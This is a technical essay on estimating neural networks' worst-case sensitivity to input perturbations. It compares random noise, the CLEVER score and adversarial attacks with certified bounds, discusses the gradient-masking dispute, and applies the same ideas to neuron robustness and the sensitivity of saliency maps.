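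The result should be reported as "at least" some value, with a certified "at most" value where one can be computed. For the two-input network, the report could read: "We searched the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 with one run of single sign flips from (−0.1, −0.1), rejecting ties and using three queries. The output rises from 0.02 to at least 0.12. Linear bounds prove that it cannot exceed 0.22." The search may therefore have missed the maximum by up to 0.10. The true shortfall is 0.08.

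The same comparison can be made for a whole test set by counting the images with a known damaging perturbation, those proved robust and those with neither result. If an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 images and a verifier proves 450 robust, the robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%. A longer search or proof attempt could narrow this range by settling some of the 150 undecided images. For networks too large to verify, the lower end is unknown, and the report should state that no certified bound is available.

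## Estimating sensitivity from samples: CLEVER and random noise

Certified bounds are impractical to compute for many large networks, so researchers have looked for less computationally intensive ways to estimate how far an output can move. The simplest is to add random noise to the input many times and record the largest change in the output. CLEVER, a more elaborate method, samples the network's gradients at random points and extrapolates from them to estimate a safe radius.

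### How far noise falls short

In the linear model, random noise usually changes the output much less than the worst-case perturbation does, because the effects of its coordinates partly cancel. At a random corner of the L∞ ball, each δᵢ is +ε or −ε with equal probability, so the terms wᵢδᵢ have random signs and their sum is typically about ε‖w‖₂ in size. At the worst corner no terms cancel, so the change is ε‖w‖₁. If all d weights are equally large, the worst corner has √d times the typical effect, which is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The gap is smaller if a few weights dominate, and it disappears if only one weight is nonzero.

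Taking more samples hardly helps. With 3,072 equal weights, the best of 100,000 random corners reaches only about 8% of the maximum, and fewer than one random corner in 10^160 reaches half of it.

The same factor appears in distances. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that, for a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, noise is likely to change the class only when it is roughly √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that does.

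Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove how rarely shorter noise succeeds. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image, and the noise comes uniformly from an L2 ball of radius kr. The chance that one noisy copy crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − 1/k²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about one in ten million when k = 10, and about 3 in 10^28 when k = 5.

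They then tested real networks. They divided three image collections into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a small convolutional network on each. They also used two ready-made ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they moved along the gradient of the loss until the class changed and recorded the length of that perturbation. Then they tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls 2, 5 and 10 times as large. The table gives percentages for test images. For the first three collections, these are medians over a set of class pairs. The noise columns show how many of the vulnerable images changed class under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations.

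| Images | Vulnerable to the gradient attack | Noise, 2 times | Noise, 5 times | Noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96 | 0.17 | 2.57 | 40.57 |
| Fashion MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 53.01 | 0.09 | 13.35 | 57.43 |
| German traffic signs | 77.00 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2 | not tested | not tested | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07 | not tested | not tested | 1.4 |

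Tested only with this noise, the ImageNet networks would have seemed very stable, although a far smaller perturbation changed their predictions on almost every image.

On CIFAR-10, the largest noise succeeded much more often than the formula predicts. At one in ten million per try, 2,000 tries would fool about 0.02% of images, but they fooled 40.57%. The gradient attack may explain the difference, because it searched along a single direction and so could have overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about 60% of the recorded one, 2,000 tries would have a roughly even chance of fooling the model. Curved boundaries may also contribute.

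Noise can reveal failures when images lie almost on the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues show that if two classes have no gap between them, the chance that noise changes a label stays above a fixed positive value regardless of dimension. But such a classifier would also be fragile in ordinary use.

Sutton and colleagues also argue that methods which certify robustness by adding noise would need exponentially many samples. This is true of a search for failures of the original network, but it is less clear that the argument applies to randomised smoothing, a well-known method of this kind. Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Its proof relies on how often the votes agree and does not require finding a rare failure.

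The gap is smaller when the output is a long list of numbers. In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) divided the relative change in a network's raw scores by the relative change in its input. They used 16,500 ImageNet photographs and DeepFool, a gradient attack that searches for small perturbations that change the predicted class. The average ratio was about 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, while random perturbations of the same lengths gave less than 2 and about 3. Noise understated the effect by a factor of roughly 40 or 50, compared with almost 400 in the linear model. The smaller gap is plausible because a random perturbation that hardly moves one score can still move many of the others. The true gap may be wider, because DeepFool doesn't try to maximise this ratio.

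Maheshwari and colleagues wanted to know how many bits of precision a network needs. Random noise is a reasonable model of rounding errors and errors from a faulty sensor, because neither is chosen to point in the worst direction.

### How CLEVER works

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It estimates a safe radius, within which no perturbation should change the class.

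Let m be the lead of the predicted class over some other class in raw score, and let K be the local Lipschitz constant of that lead, its steepest slope anywhere in a ball of radius R. A perturbation of size s can reduce the lead by at most Ks. The class therefore cannot change to the other one within

min(m/K, R).

For example, if the lead is 3 and the steepest slope K is 10, the safe radius is 0.3. This radius is a certified bound if K is exact or a proved upper limit. CLEVER instead uses a statistical estimate of K.

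1. **Sample.** Draw 1,024 random points from the ball. At each one, compute the gradient of the lead by a backward pass and take its dual norm.
2. **Keep the maximum.** Record only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
3. **Repeat** this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. **Fit a distribution** to the 500 maxima and read off its upper end point, a.
5. **Convert.** Use a in place of K in the formula. To cover every wrong class, repeat the procedure for each and take the smallest radius.

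Step 4 relies on extreme value theory, the study of how the largest values in random samples behave. If the maxima of ever larger samples settle into a stable pattern, after suitable rescaling, that pattern belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end. The probability that a maximum falls below y is

exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for larger y,

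where b sets the spread and c the shape. Suppose most of the 500 maxima lie between 8 and 9.5, and they thin out towards 10. The fit might put a at 10.2, above every slope in the sample, and a lead of 3 would then give a safe radius of about 0.29.

The extrapolation can correct for a maximum slightly beyond the samples, but not for a steep region that the samples never enter, because such a region has no effect on the 500 maxima. In the two-input network, the steep unit is on in about 3% of the square, so 1,024 points would almost certainly find it. With thousands of inputs, a steep region can occupy a tiny share of the ball and still contain the worst perturbation. Missing it is dangerous because a slope estimate that is too low gives a safe radius that is too large.

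Uniform sampling from a large ball makes this worse. Weng and colleagues used R = 5. Half of the volume of a 3,072-dimensional L2 ball lies within about 0.02% of the radius from the surface, so nearly every sample is almost exactly 5 away from the image. Most of their L2 estimates were below 2, so the samples hardly ever came from the region estimated to be safe.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test. On every network, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93% of images. This supports the choice of curve for the sampled maxima, but it doesn't show that the curve ends at the true maximum. The theory also fits ReLU networks imperfectly. Their gradient is constant within each linear piece, so its norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for a network with one hidden layer. With enough samples, the maxima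 would all equal the largest of these values instead of following a reverse Weibull curve. In a large network, there may be so many pieces that this makes no practical difference.

### Estimates that attacks refuted

A valid safe radius cannot exceed the length of any perturbation that changes the class. Weng and colleagues compared their estimates with perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack. The table shows the L2 results for 100 ImageNet photographs and randomly chosen target classes.

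| Network | Average estimated safe radius | Average length of the attack's perturbation | Images where the estimate was too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | at least 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | at least 2% |
| Inception v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | at least 23% |

The figures in the last column are minimums because a better attack might find shorter perturbations. Weng and colleagues point out that on Inception v3, the estimates that were too large exceeded the length of the attack's perturbation by only a fairly small amount.

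The estimates were worse on some of the smaller networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, attack perturbations towards the runner-up class averaged 0.262 in length, but the estimated safe radius averaged 0.599. On a handwritten-digit network whose ReLU units had an upper limit, the average estimate exceeded the average perturbation length for all three kinds of target class.

In the L∞ norm, no estimate for the three ImageNet networks exceeded the attack's length. But with random targets, the average estimates were five or six times smaller than the best attack's average length, so large errors could go unnoticed.

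CLEVER is also slow. On Inception v3, a batch of 1,024 gradients took 8.9 seconds on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, so 500 batches took about 74 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough for a similar estimate.

### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that a network can score well on CLEVER without being robust. For example, a fragile network could round every pixel to one of 255 levels before its first layer. The rounding hardly changes the image, but it makes the output constant except for jumps where a pixel crosses from one level to the next. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so the estimated slope is zero and the estimated safe radius is as large as the method allows.

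The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function then meets the theory's conditions, and narrower ramps make it less likely that any sample lands on one. With 3,072 values in the image and 512,000 samples, the ramps would have to take up well under a billionth of each step for the samples to probably miss them all. A ramp that narrow is below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, so in practice it would be a jump again.

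Goodfellow's second argument is that no real network strictly meets these conditions, because on a digital computer any function that isn't constant changes in jumps. Gradients can also round to zero inside a network when its units saturate. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed. Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER's estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

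Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied six months later in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They wrote that CLEVER uses raw scores, so saturation in the final conversion to probabilities does not affect it. They added that it samples gradients at many random points, so it is likely to sample beyond a small masked area around the image. For rounding and similar operations, they adopted BPDA, Athalye and colleagues' backward-pass approximation. They described CLEVER as a white-box tool for designers, who know what their network does to its input.

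They tested this on a DenseNet, an ImageNet classifier with 121 layers. One version reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and another applied JPEG compression. The table shows the average estimated L2 safe radius.

| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

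With BPDA, neither transformation raised the estimate, so the masking no longer made the network look more robust. BPDA therefore handles the staircase example, but only if the user knows that the staircase is there.

But it doesn't make the result a safe radius for the network with rounding. Three-bit colour sends a brightness of 127 (out of 255) to 96 but leaves 128 unchanged, so a change of 1 before rounding can become a change of 32 afterwards. The formula m/K doesn't account for such jumps. The reply also has no general remedy for the silent failures, since it assumes that backpropagation works.

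The same paper presents a version of CLEVER that uses curvature. It takes the exact slope at the image and estimates only how fast the slope can change nearby. On a small CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, the estimated safe radius averaged 0.036 with this version and 0.049 with the original, while perturbations from an attack averaged 0.264. This version also takes the largest curvature from random samples, so its radius is still an estimate.

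A hill climber's result may be far below the worst case, but it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network. CLEVER's estimate can be too high or too low, and it comes with no input to check. If CLEVER estimates a safe radius of 0.30 and a search finds a damaging perturbation of length 0.25, that input refutes the estimate, but a failed search wouldn't confirm it. The rounding in Goodfellow's example would hardly affect a hill climber such as Square Attack, which at a radius of 8/255 moves a pixel by up to 16/255, or about 16 rounding steps.

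Weng and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the score, which is to help decide whether to search longer. A large gap between the estimate and the best known attack may mean that a stronger attack exists.

### Single units and neurons

Outputs other than class decisions also have a worst-case sensitivity. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines how far a small L2 perturbation can move the response of a single unit in an image network, and compares the result with neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. To put both on one scale, the paper divides the largest change found by the standard deviation of the unit's or neural site's responses to ordinary images.

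For the networks, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100 random starting points with 250 steps each, searching separately for the highest and lowest response. Each run began in a ball twice the required size and ended in one of the required size. The step size started large and shrank by 10% whenever progress stopped.

The researchers couldn't compute gradients through the brain, so they fitted a network to recordings from 21 sites, ran PGD on that model and showed the monkey the resulting images. They then retrained the model on the new responses and repeated the process over six days. For perturbations of length 1, the effect on the real neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Gaussian noise produced much smaller responses, which may be why earlier studies underestimated how sensitive these neurons are.

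The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a normally trained ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Images from a site's least preferred categories, after perturbations of length 10, produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from its most preferred categories.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained units are at least as robust as the neurons. They argue that further experiments could only strengthen this conclusion, because a better model would reveal more sensitivity in the neurons. That is true for the neurons, but PGD also gives only a lower limit on the networks' sensitivity, so a better search on the networks could reverse a slight difference. A large error is unlikely, because strong gradient attacks usually come close to the worst case on adversarially trained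 colour-image networks. Running a hill climber on the same units would be a useful check.

Hill climbing directly on the neurons would have been much harder. Each image took 200 milliseconds to present, so a five-hour session allowed about 90,000 presentations. Dividing these among the 882 images tested at each radius on the last day gives about 100 noisy queries per image.

### How much an explanation can change

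*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) applies the same idea to saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Its measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest distance between the map for the original image and the map for any image in the ball around it. A large value means two nearly identical images can receive very different explanations.

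They looked for this maximum by randomly sampling 50 points from an L∞ ball of radius 0.1. They scaled each map to length 1 before comparing, so two maps are at most 2 apart. The table gives averages over 50 images. The gradient map is the gradient of the output multiplied by the image. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a black image. Smoothing averages the maps of 200 noisy copies of the image.

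| Explanation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.90 | 0.48 |

A distance of 1.16 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between the two maps, and 0.59 to about 34 degrees.

Yeh and colleagues see it as an advantage that sampling can estimate max-sensitivity robustly. Repeated samples may well give similar values, but these are only lower bounds on the true maximum. The shortfall should be smaller than in the linear model, because a map has many entries and the distance between two maps cannot exceed 2. For the plain gradient on ImageNet, the true average can be at most 1.7 times the reported one. For the smoothed gradient, it could be up to 3.4 times as large, so sampling could underestimate sensitivity more for the method that looks more stable.

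Smoothing has some theoretical support. Yeh and colleagues prove that the true max-sensitivity of a smoothed map is no greater than a weighted average of the original method's max-sensitivity at nearby inputs. However, the proof covers maps that have not been scaled to length 1, so it doesn't settle the comparison in the table. Yeh and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which researchers deliberately constructed nearly indistinguishable images with very different maps.

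Hill climbing suits this problem because PGD would need the gradient of the map. In a ReLU network the gradient changes only at the boundaries between linear pieces, so differentiating it again gives almost no information about those changes. A hill climber could use the distance between the two maps as its objective without differentiating it. The amount of computation depends on the explanation. If each smoothed map takes 200 gradients, a climb of 1,000 queries would take 200,000, compared with 10,000 for the 50 random samples.
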